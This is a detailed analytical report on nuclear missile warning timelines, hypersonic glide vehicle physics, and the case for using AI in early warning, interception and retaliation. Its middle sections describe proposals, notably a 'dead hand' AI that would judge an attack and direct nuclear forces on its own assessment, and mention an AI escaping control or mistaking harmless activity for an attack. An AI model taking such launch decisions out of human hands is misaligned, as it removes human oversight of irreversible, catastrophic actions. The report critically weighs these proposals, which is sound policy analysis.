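# Hypersonic missiles, shrinking warning times and the case for AI in nuclear early warning

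## How a missile warning is checked, minute by minute

Nuclear early warning is the detection of a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States and Russia have run networks of satellites and large radars for this purpose since the Cold War, and China is building one. Early warning is the first stage of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and communications links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

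Newer weapons have revived an old worry about how much warning such a network gives. Hypersonic glide vehicles ride up on a rocket, then glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Fractional orbital weapons go into orbit and come down before completing a circuit of the Earth. Some strategists and officials think such weapons will leave so little time that artificial intelligence must judge whether an attack is real, or even choose the response. Others reply that warning times were already only minutes in the Cold War, and that a country whose forces can survive a first strike does not need to rush. It therefore helps to know how those minutes are used in the case American planners built the system for, a salvo of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from Russia.

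### Why anyone would have to decide within half an hour

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. A president who wants to answer an attack with nuclear weapons can launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report the attack but before the incoming warheads explode, or ride out the first strike and retaliate with the forces that survive.

The phrase "launch under attack" can refer to different moments. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" as a launch after sensors have detected an attack but before any warhead has landed, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified records. In *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) uses "launch under attack" only for a launch after the first detonations.

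Most of the pressure to launch early comes from the missiles in silos. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can leave their bases if warning comes soon enough. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, notes that the United States can detect an attack on its silos, cannot move the missiles to safety, and has a command system that can fire them promptly. The president could therefore have to choose between using the missiles and losing them. A launch could not be reversed, because nobody can disable an ICBM once it has left the silo.

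Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed. After a small attack the United States would still have hundreds of ICBMs, along with its bombers and submarines. (Whether it needs the early option at all depends on how much would survive the worst attack, which is a separate question.)

The other reason to hurry is fear of a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders who would order retaliation or destroy their command posts. Wright and Fetter (2026) point out in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* that the key command posts are few, whereas American weapons are spread across hundreds of hardened silos, bombers that can disperse, and submarines at sea. The United States guards against a decapitation strike with aircraft from which leaders can keep commanding, and with procedures that let the president order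 a strike before the warheads land, though those procedures also add to the haste.

American policy has been to keep the option to launch on warning without depending on it. A Reagan directive said the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what it would do. Chambers and colleagues describe the same stance across several later administrations. The last formal Nuclear Posture Review dates from 2022, and in August 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* reported that the Pentagon was conducting a less formal strategy review.

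### What the sensors pick up

The engines of a modern long-range missile burn for about three minutes, and the warheads coast for the rest of the flight. While the engines burn, their exhaust plume gives off a bright infrared signal that high-orbit satellites can detect within about a minute of launch. The American satellites come from two programs, the Defense Support Program and its successor, the Space-Based Infrared System. Analysts use the plume to work out where the rocket took off, what type of booster it is and how it is climbing.

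Warning teams use the same facts, together with the notices that launching states publish to keep aircraft clear, to recognise ordinary space launches. They get regular practice, since China and Russia made 110 space launches in 2025, about two a week, by Wright and Fetter's count. When the engines stop, the plume disappears, and a satellite that detects plumes has little left to observe.

Ground radars detect the warhead itself by sending out radio pulses and picking up the echoes. The main American early-warning radars are in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom, covering the shortest routes over the Arctic, and others are in Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. They have a range of about 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres against a warhead on the usual path, a high ballistic arc called the minimum-energy trajectory because it covers a given distance with the least energy. From the Russian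 missile field at Vypolzovo to Washington, 7,500 kilometres away, the arc peaks at an altitude of about 1,370 kilometres.

The warhead's great height helps the radars, because the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. But the warhead still has to fly into view, and better data processing cannot make that happen sooner. Once the radars detect it, operators can calculate where it will land, because it moves predictably under gravity. On a normal ICBM flight they can do this about 20 minutes before impact.

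American practice requires an attack to show up on two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radars. This rule is called dual phenomenology. It is used because two such sensors are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. For example, a patch of heat that resembles a missile plume on an infrared satellite returns no radar echo.

Sources differ on when the rule applies. Chambers and colleagues write that signals must meet it before the system treats them as a viable threat. Wright and Fetter write that, under current doctrine, the president can launch the silo missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Hays thinks a satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president. These accounts are consistent if one kind of sensor is enough to start the telephone calls but two are required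 for a launch on warning, which is also the sequence in the published timeline.

### The timeline for an ICBM attack

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a persistent critic of launch on warning, published the timeline in 2019. Wright and Fetter use it as their baseline for an ICBM attack. It refers repeatedly to two headquarters. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and STRATCOM, the US Strategic Command, runs the nuclear forces.

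| Minutes after launch | What happens | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume; the data go to warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM, the Pentagon's command centre and elsewhere | Sensing |
| 1 to 4 | Analysts establish launch point, booster type and ascent | Judgement on sensor data |
| 4 | NORAD and STRATCOM teams must report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat; their commanders get a first briefing | Judgement |
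| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach | People reaching each other |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one | People reaching each other |
| 10 | Radars detect the warheads; teams confirm the attack and update the predicted targets | Sensing |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears the update and deliberates with advisers | Judgement |
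| 30 | Warheads detonate | |

Staff need five minutes to get people on the line, the longest step before the president starts to deliberate. The first look at the data takes three minutes. Hays describes the calls as a series of escalating conferences. The first assesses the warning, a missile attack conference follows if the evidence gets stronger, and the last oversees the sending of orders. Faster calls would give the president longer to think, but only satellite data would be available during the added time. Under the two-sensor rule, a launch on warning would still have to wait for radar data at minute 10.

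The table jumps from minute 17 to minute 30, but carrying out a launch order takes up some of that time. A president who orders a launch must prove his identity with codes from a card he carries. The Pentagon and STRATCOM then turn the order into a short encrypted message, which the missile crews validate before acting. Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar at the James Martin Center, estimates that the launch process takes two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. According to a 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive's collection, Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The two ICBM figures may not measure the same thing, since a missile that has just left its silo is not yet clear of the explosions it is meant to escape. If RAND's figure is right, the president would have to order the launch by about minute 23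 for the missiles to escape.

That allows a rough estimate of the decision window, the time from when a leader learns of an attack to the last moment when forces can still carry out an order before impact. It opens between minutes 4 and 9 and closes between minutes 17 and 23, so it lasts between 8 and 19 minutes. Most other published figures are consistent with this estimate but cover different parts of the same half hour. A Congressional Research Service note on who may order a launch cites analysts who give the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Wright and Fetter's "as little as 20 minutes" covers the time from the first alert to the president until the explosions.

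The half hour is itself the generous case. Missiles from submarines close to the American coast might arrive in half the time, according to the Congressional Research Service. If every step took as long as it does in Blair's table, the first warhead would then explode five minutes after the end of the briefing. (An orbital weapon, on Wright and Fetter's figures, would take about 20 minutes in all.)

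### How much of this the official record confirms

Blair reconstructed his timeline from outside government, though he was well placed to do so. He recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a young officer in 1972–74, and he later wrote a study of the subject for the congressional Office of Technology Assessment that the Pentagon classified so highly that nobody has managed to locate it. He was also a campaigner who wanted to show how tight the schedule is. Other public accounts rely on him too. In an NPR report carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017), a warning team in Colorado has three minutes to tell a real missile from a false alarm, but the expert in the report was Blair, so its match with minutes 1 to 4 of his table does not independently confirm them.

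The evidence for the sensing steps is stronger. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, writes that Chinese warning satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes, with large radars corroborating the detection. These figures are close to Blair's, although they describe another country's satellites.

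The closest thing to an official figure for the human steps dates from 1961. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, assured a senator that 15 minutes of warning would be enough to assess the evidence, convene the president and other leaders, transmit an order and launch the alert bombers and part of the Atlas missile force. Shortly before, analysts working for the National Security Council had considered the same 15 minutes hardly enough. McNamara's estimate was also somewhat more optimistic than Blair's sequence, which takes about 16 minutes from the first satellite detection to the end of deliberation, with the launch still to come. However, McNamara was describing a different and cruder system.

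Chambers and colleagues provide the closest thing to a current official account. They interviewed 33 specialists, including retired STRATCOM commanders, and backed the public text with a classified annex. Their description has the same main elements as Blair's: human analysts who weigh the sensor data against the international situation, the two-sensor rule, and conferences among advisers that will probably have begun before the president joins. They are vaguer about timing, saying that a president facing a massive strike on the silos would have "a limited number of minutes".

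Blair (2007) called much of this process quasi-automatic and likened it to "going to war by checklist". Chambers and colleagues disagree, describing a president and advisers who go back and forth between working out what is happening and weighing responses. In their account, a nuclear order is one possible outcome, with no presumption in its favour.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. Chambers and colleagues consider crises that last hours or days as well as minutes, and they concede that there is most back-and-forth when time pressure is lowest. They also accept that the conference system has to allow a quick decision when the silo missiles are at stake, which is the case Blair was writing about. The Congressional Research Service quotes a blunter description from Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, who said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness". Chambers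 and colleagues add that most of the people likely to advise a president in such a conference have had minimal exposure to the procedure.

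## The argument that shorter warning requires AI, and who makes it

The argument that newer weapons will shrink the president's 8 to 19 minutes until software has to do part of the work is scattered across several essays. Put together in its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. New weapons arrive sooner than older ones, or sensors pick them up later.
2. The decision window therefore becomes shorter than the time people need to understand a warning, choose a response and send an order.
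3. A state that cannot answer an attack in time will not deter one.
4. Software can assess an attack, and if necessary select a response, in the time that is left.
5. No other remedy is better.

If all five premises hold, a state should let AI judge whether an attack is real, and perhaps let it respond. The first three describe a problem and the last two a solution, so a reader can accept that warning times are shrinking and still prefer another remedy.

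The third premise depends heavily on the meaning of "in time", which proponents take to be before the warheads land or before the command system breaks down. A state whose submarines could retaliate the next day would be too late by that standard, but an attacker would still have good reason to fear it. The dispute over the fourth premise is about whether software, though fast, would be right often enough when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

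### Lowther and McGiffin's "dead hand"

The best-known version of this argument is Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). Lowther taught courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force. McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology, according to the Air Force's Air University, which republished the article. The title refers to Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built to ensure retaliation even if its leaders could no longer give orders.

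Lowther and McGiffin call the problem attack-time compression and accept that it is old. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. ICBMs cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and American officials still believed they could act in time. The case for AI therefore depends on what has changed since submarine-launched missiles appeared.

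Their list of new weapons includes Avangard, a Russian glide vehicle, and hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under engine power at more than five times the speed of sound. But it also includes Poseidon, an underwater drone, and stealthy cruise missiles such as the Kh-102. Most cruise missiles that attack targets on land fly slower than sound, and they shorten warning because radars have trouble detecting them. Much of the argument is therefore about late detection, and faster analysis does little about a missile that no sensor has detected.

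Lowther and McGiffin put the new decision time at six minutes at most. The figure seems to come from Rich Moore, a RAND engineer they quote, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. But that is a flight time, so the president would have less than six minutes to decide. At Mach 5, the speed they cite, a missile covers about 540 kilometres in six minutes, so it would have to be launched fairly close to its target.

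They also worry that an attacker would use such missiles first against the command system. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a reply to critics, Lowther (2019) distinguishes the "thick line", the full peacetime network, from the "thin line", the part that should survive an attack. He fears that both could fail before a president has weighed the evidence and given an order. On this view, the president has to act before orders stop getting through. Sturdier communications would allow more time without any AI, although Lowther doubts that the planned modernisation goes far enough.

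Before turning to AI, Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, for example by putting ICBMs on trucks and trains instead of in silos. It could improve its intelligence about enemy preparations and strike first when an attack looked imminent, a policy they call "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles near Russian and Chinese territory, giving both countries equally little warning and a reason to negotiate. They think this approach produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but admit it would fail if one power, such as China, refused to take part.

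Their fourth option is an AI system that would use responses the president had approved in advance for each kind of attack. It would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. They point out that this goes further than Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the threat.

A president could think the options through on a quiet day, but nobody would weigh the actual event, which the president and advisers do in the conferences that Chambers and colleagues describe.

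Lowther and McGiffin are less sure of the idea than their title suggests. They write that AI has had many failures, and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as a machine learned the board game Go. They say AI that helps detect an attack and match it to a planned response might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They add that which option the country picks is not their primary concern.

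That leaves the fifth premise, that no other remedy is better, largely unargued. They object that the stronger second strike would upend a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, that a first strike might kill the leadership and damage the arsenal, and that it would kill many Americans. The last objection is weak, because faster retaliation would not stop warheads already in flight and so would not save those people either.

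Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That fairly describes the article's fourth option, but the article also offered three others. Lowther complained that critics had attacked a straw man, but he did not withdraw the idea. He still found it easy to imagine that "detect, decide, direct" would become "decide, detect, direct". He also argued that AI need not be perfect, because people are not perfect either and layers of security have so far prevented disaster. The point about layers is a good argument for software that adds a check, but it counts against a system that runs from detection to launch by itself, because that system removes the human layers.

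Lowther's more recent suggestion is more modest. It appears in Keating's (2025) Vox article, *When it comes to nukes and AI, people are worried about the wrong thing*. According to a summary of that article, 112.ua's *AI is Changing the US Nuclear Strategy*, Lowther imagines software that reminds a president in a crisis which response the president had already chosen for the situation. He also thinks AI might make fewer errors than people under such pressure.

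### Proponents since then

Christopher Stone, a Pentagon adviser on space policy in 2018–19, makes the most dramatic claim about time in an essay for the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues, 2026). He starts from the same history, in which the time available fell from hours to 30 minutes and then to 15, and says that in some scenarios decision windows may shrink "from minutes to mere seconds". He gives three reasons: gliders can fly below the view of ground radars, high-orbit warning satellites may leave gaps in tracking, and AI will speed up an attacker's targeting. He does not work through a scenario or calculate a time.

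Stone wants AI to speed up command and control, but with a human always in the loop and a failsafe in case the system escapes control. These demands are hard to reconcile with his estimate, which leaves a person only seconds. The phone calls alone take five minutes in Blair's timeline, so that person could do little more than approve what the software proposed. Stone himself warns that AI may mistake harmless activity for an attack and set off an escalation before operators can intervene.

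Other supporters want AI to have a much smaller role. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that AI that recognises patterns faster than people could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, though it might also report an attack that was not happening. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) notes that warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. According to 112.ua, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that the command was looking for ways to use machine learning to assist decisions.

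Hardly anyone in office has endorsed the strong version of the argument, in which AI orders the retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, sees a growing international consensus against it. He cites the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement on nuclear launches. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to delegate a launch to machines, partly because there is so little data to train them on.

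A state might also automate retaliation for a reason unrelated to short warning. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, raises the possibility of governments using automated nuclear systems offensively, to make their threats more effective. Evidence about missile flight times would not show whether that is a good reason to automate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

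In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, brought the argument about speed to a wider public. Claude was then one of the few AI models available for classified military work. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the exchange that soured relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check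 with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every contract version it had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

An unnamed defence official gave different details in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. The official said the meeting took place in January and the hypothetical weapon was an ICBM. In this version, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out, which Anthropic also denied.

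Michael gave his own version on a podcast in early March, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said that when he raised the case of a Chinese hypersonic missile, Anthropic offered an exception for it, and then another for a drone swarm. He did not want to rely on exceptions because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. His account supports Anthropic's claim that it was willing to allow missile defence, but does not show whether Amodei suggested a phone call.

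The Pentagon and Anthropic still disagreed about who should decide on uses that nobody had thought of yet. The Pentagon wanted terms permitting "all lawful use". Anthropic kept its two restrictions and argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. By early March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had said it would sue.

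The hypothetical was about shooting missiles down, and none of these accounts describes AI ordering a nuclear strike. A senior defence official told the Post that a human would stay in the loop for every decision on the use of nuclear weapons and that the Pentagon was not considering any policy to hand that decision to AI.

### Why interception runs on a faster clock

On the podcast, Michael imagined the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to the Chinese missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. He considered it low risk to let a machine fire, because the engagement would be in space, against something already attacking.

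He was talking about Golden Dome, the missile defence program that Trump ordered in January 2025, which is supposed to include interceptors in orbit. That explains the 90 seconds, because stopping a long-range missile before it releases warheads and decoys requires hitting it while its engines are burning, within about three minutes of launch. The same limit applies to the rocket that lifts a glider.

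Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, works out how much of those three minutes a defence could use:

| Seconds after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | Satellites can reliably detect the missile |
| 45 | The defence has tracked it long enough to calculate a first aim point |
| 75 | An interceptor fires, if someone has taken 30 seconds to decide |
| 175 | Last moment at which a hit still makes the warhead fall short |
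| 180 | The engines stop |

An interceptor therefore has 130 seconds to reach the missile if nobody deliberates, and 100 seconds if someone takes half a minute. The difference is expensive. In one arrangement that Wright analyses, 2,000 satellites spread evenly along their orbits, an interceptor may have to travel about 510 kilometres. A satellite that fires at the first opportunity would weigh about 855 kilograms. One that waits 30 seconds has to fly faster and needs far more fuel, and would weigh about 2,490. (Booz Allen Hamilton, the company whose proposal Wright was examining, had in mind 40 to 80 kilograms.)

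Designers of space interceptors thus have a strong reason to leave out the human decision, and it would apply to ordinary ICBMs even if nobody had built a glider. The 90 seconds don't show that presidents have less time than they used to. In Blair's timeline, at 75 seconds the warning teams have had the satellite data for about 15 seconds and the president has not heard anything yet.

A mistaken shot also does far less harm than a mistaken retaliation. Wright's concern is wasting an interceptor on a missile that posed no serious threat when few other interceptors are within reach. But Michael's example makes the risk look a little smaller than it is. After 45 seconds, a defence's operators would know very little about what kind of rocket they were tracking or where it was going, so they might destroy an ordinary space launcher, and doing so would look like an attack. A hit on a real missile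 is unlikely to destroy the warhead, which could still explode wherever it came down.

AI cannot do much about the first 45 seconds. Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue that AI tracking would let interceptors fire very early. Wright thinks this would be ineffective even if it were possible, because an interceptor that leaves before the missile's course is clear has to carry extra fuel to correct its own course. An opponent could also reduce the time available. Pentagon studies found that designers could make long-range missiles burn out in less than a minute. That would leave under 15 seconds between the first aim point and burnout, too little for an interceptor to get far, whether a person or AI fired it.

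### What Golden Dome's leaders want AI to do

General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, said at a conference in September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become more automated as the threat accelerates. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that other senior officers also see a key role for AI in the system.

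Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the program and describe the decisions the software would have to make. In a large attack, hundreds of missiles might rise at once, with several interceptors able to reach each of them. The software would have to assign interceptors to missiles, leave some missiles for later defences, and recognise which apparent launches were decoys or debris. People could not make those choices shot by shot in a few seconds.

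They complain that Guetlein did not explain who decides that the threat has accelerated, or which shots the system should not take. They want people to write those rules in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning in seconds without human involvement, because the authorities set the rules beforehand and practised them against thousands of real launches.

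In Lowther and McGiffin's system, people also decide beforehand and a machine acts. But a false siren sends people to shelters for no reason, and Israel has been able to check its rules against many real attacks, while no country has similar experience with nuclear attacks. In air and missile defence, holding fire can also be the worse mistake. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite the drone that killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, in January 2024. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor.

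### Which premises each job for AI needs

These proposals give AI four different jobs, and the case for one does not carry over to the others.

| Job for AI | What has to be true | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Software finds launches sooner or more reliably than present methods | A false alert for people to check, or a missed launch |
| Judging whether it is an attack | As an aid to analysts: software makes them faster or more accurate. In place of analysts: all five premises, though the software need not choose a response | A false warning to the president, or a real one that arrives too late |
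| Steering interceptors | Software can track and assign targets in seconds, and the interceptors work | A wasted interceptor, a missed missile or an attack on a harmless rocket |
| Ordering retaliation | All five premises, with software that can also choose the response | A nuclear war started by error |

Better detection and software that helps analysts check reports would be worth having even if warning times had not changed since 1960. The case for automated interception also does not depend on new weapons having shortened the decision window, because the three-minute burn determines how quickly interception must happen.

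Machine-speed assessment, in which software judges the attack with little or no human review, needs a much stronger case. A fast verdict could help get bombers off their runways and leaders to safety, and a mistake there would be alarming but reversible. But if the verdict feeds a decision to launch on warning, the argument requires nearly everything that automated retaliation requires. The window has to be too short for human analysts, a later response has to be useless as a deterrent, and the software has to be right.

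The president would still formally give the order. But with two minutes left and no time to question the software, much would depend on whoever had set its threshold for calling something an attack. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, made a similar point to the Post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He thought having a human in the loop was not enough, and asked how far AI would influence that person's decision.

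## Trajectory calculations for glide vehicles and cruise missiles

The first premise in the case for AI is that new weapons arrive sooner or that sensors detect them later. These two claims can be tested separately using physics. Flight time depends on a missile's speed and the length of its path, while detection time depends on how hot the missile is, how high it flies and where the sensors are. For glide vehicles, the claim about later detection is much stronger than the claim about earlier arrival.

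Tracy and Wright (2021) tested both claims with a computer model in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*. They gave a one-tonne glider and a one-tonne ballistic warhead the same rocket, so that any difference in arrival time would come from their paths. The rocket was the Minotaur IV, a converted ICBM. The glider was based on the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 (HTV-2), an experimental American craft that flew on that rocket in 2010 and 2011.

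### How a glider loses its speed

In the model, the rocket sends the glider briefly above the atmosphere. The glider re-enters at 7.1 kilometres per second, pulls out of its dive and starts to glide 10.1 minutes after launch. By then it is 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 kilometres, and has slowed to 6.1 kilometres per second.

From there it only gets slower, because a body that gets lift from the air also gets drag. The HTV-2's lift-to-drag ratio is about 2.6, meaning that each 2.6 units of lift cost one unit of drag. For level flight, Tracy and Wright's equations reduce roughly to:

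deceleration = (g − v²/r) ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the glider's speed and r is its distance from the centre of the Earth. The term v²/r appears because the ground curves away beneath a fast glider, so the air has to support less of its weight. At 6 kilometres per second the air supports less than half the weight, and the glider slows by about 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 kilometres per second it loses speed twice as fast. In the full model, a glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres. It also sinks as it slows, because it needs denser air to produce enough lift.

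A ballistic warhead avoids nearly all this drag by travelling through space, but it follows a longer, high-arching minimum-energy trajectory.

### Five minutes saved between Russia and the United States

Tracy and Wright estimate that a hypersonic glider would take 25 minutes to fly the roughly 8,000 kilometres from western Russia to the eastern United States, compared with about 30 minutes for an ICBM on a minimum-energy trajectory.

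But an ICBM can also fly a depressed trajectory, a lower and shorter ballistic path that gets it to the target sooner but reduces its payload or range. On this path it arrives before the glider, and its lead grows with distance because drag slows the glider. At 7.1 kilometres per second, a missile would take 19 minutes to cover 8,100 kilometres even if it reached full speed at once, so a depressed trajectory over that distance probably takes a little over 20. The warhead enters the atmosphere at a shallow angle, so it spends longer in the air and loses much of its speed near the end. A warhead shaped to produce some lift could dive more steeply and save another 15 to 30 seconds.

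Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to cut the time for a response by much. That is too dismissive if gliders are compared with the ordinary ICBM flight on which Blair based his timeline. Five minutes is a sixth of that flight but a much larger share of the decision window. If every other step took as long as before, the rough estimate of 8 to 19 minutes for that window would fall to 3 to 14. Tracy and Wright argue more convincingly that a state wanting to save those five minutes could have used a ballistic missile.

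Officials have cited much larger time savings. In 2019 the commander of STRATCOM told senators that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon might take half that or less, depending on its design and where it was launched. Tracy and Wright point out that the time is saved by launching from closer. A ballistic missile fired from a submarine near the coast saves just as much time.

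Critics of the gliders have exaggerated too. The Union of Concerned Scientists headlined a press release *New Study Says Hypersonic Missiles Slower and More Easily Detected*, but the claim about speed is true only in comparison with depressed trajectories. The Congressional Research Service takes a middle position in a primer updated in May 2026. It says a glider would not travel faster than a ballistic warhead, but differs from one in its ability to change course.

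### Would a better glider be faster?

The Pentagon disputed the study, and Breaking Defense (2021) raised the question of whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, is a good guide to newer weapons. Tracy and Wright accept that it might not be. The HTV-2 has a fairly low lift-to-drag ratio, and a glider with a higher one would fly farther and keep more of its speed, although the heat on its leading edges may limit how much designers can raise the ratio.

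There is a limit, though, to how much a better glider could shorten the flight. In the 8,100-kilometre case, the glider covers the last 5,000 kilometres in about 16 minutes, by the simplified formula. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 4, it would take about 15. Even an impossible glider with no drag, launched on the same rocket and holding 6.1 kilometres per second to the end, would take a little under 14 minutes, saving about two and a half. A more powerful rocket would shorten the flight further, but it would help a ballistic warhead as well.

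The single test vehicle is a bigger problem for other conclusions. Controllers lost contact with the HTV-2 during both of its flights, so the data behind the model come from incomplete tests. Tracy and Wright used a simple approximation for the pull-up out of the dive because they lacked the data for anything better. They calculated a glide range of 7,630 kilometres, close to the 7,500 estimated earlier by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but both estimates are for the same vehicle, so we can infer little from them about how Russia's Avangard or China's DF-17 handles. In an online supplement to *Hypersonic Weapons*, Wright and Tracy (2023) considered the effect of higher lift-to-drag ratios and of new satellite sensors.

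### What satellites can see

A glider launches on the same sort of rocket as an ICBM, so satellites should detect its plume just as quickly. Even authors who worry about gliders generally accept this. The flight after the engines stop poses the harder problem. Unlike a ballistic warhead coasting through space, a glider flies through the atmosphere, and its skin heats to well over 1,000 degrees Celsius.

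Tracy and Wright calculated how brightly such a surface would glow in the infrared and compared the result with what American satellites can detect. They expressed brightness in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power emitted in a given direction.

| | Defense Support Program (older) | Space-Based Infrared System (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Faintest source it can reliably detect | About 20 kW per steradian | About 6 kW per steradian |
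| Where the figure comes from | Scud missiles that it detected in the 1991 Gulf War | A 2004 study of a hypothetical satellite of this type |
| Speed at which the glider becomes too dim | 3.5 km per second | 1.6 km per second |
| Altitude at that point | About 37 km | About 26 km |

A glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second would stay bright enough for the older satellites to detect for 19 minutes, in which time it would cover about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer satellites could detect it almost to the end of that range. On a flight from Russia to the United States, the glide lasts about 16 minutes, so the glider should reach its target before it becomes too dim for either to detect.

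The brightness calculation for this vehicle is well supported. A separate, more detailed airflow simulation by Niu and colleagues gave 105 kilowatts per steradian in one infrared band, compared with Tracy and Wright's 113. The sensitivity of the newer satellites is less certain because the real figures are secret. The model also places the satellite directly overhead, and more or less of the hot surface would be visible from another angle.

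Government statements are much more pessimistic. In 2020 the Pentagon's head of research and engineering said hypersonic missiles were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets its newer satellites could track. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, writes that current warning satellites do not easily detect, identify or track the hypersonic weapons rivals are designing. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an air-power research group, says China and Russia developed several long-range missiles to evade the Space-Based Infrared System in particular.

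Some of this disagreement arises because an object can be much dimmer than a rocket plume and still be bright enough to detect. The plume of a large rocket gives off more than 1,000 kilowatts per steradian, so something 20 times dimmer would still give off more than 50, which is above both detection limits.

Range explains more of the difference. GAO was writing about tactical weapons as well as strategic ones, and shorter-range gliders fly more slowly. The DF-17 has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. If it glided like the HTV-2, it would need to start its glide at only about 3 to 3.5 kilometres per second, which is at or below the speed at which the older satellites can no longer detect a glider. Tracy and Wright's result is therefore strongest for the intercontinental attack that matters most to an American president, and weaker for a missile aimed at Guam or Japan.

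A satellite that can see a hot spot may not be able to follow it reliably against the ground and clouds while hundreds of other objects are in flight. Tracy and Wright say tracking is "likely feasible" through most of the flight, but nobody has publicly shown that the older satellites can do it.

### What radars miss

The stronger case for shorter warning concerns radar. The curve of the Earth limits how far away a ground radar can see a low object. A good approximation of that distance is:

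d = √(2Rh)

where R is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 kilometres, and h is the object's altitude. For a glider at 50 kilometres, d is about 800 kilometres. For a ballistic warhead at the top of its arc, at 1,370 kilometres, the same formula gives about 4,200, which fits the known range of the American warning radars. (The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly and stretches the horizon by about 15 per cent, which doesn't change the picture.)

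By the end of a flight from Russia, the glider would have descended to an altitude of about 40 kilometres and slowed to about 4 kilometres per second. A radar beside the target would first detect it about 710 kilometres away, roughly three minutes before impact, compared with about 20 minutes of radar warning for an ICBM.

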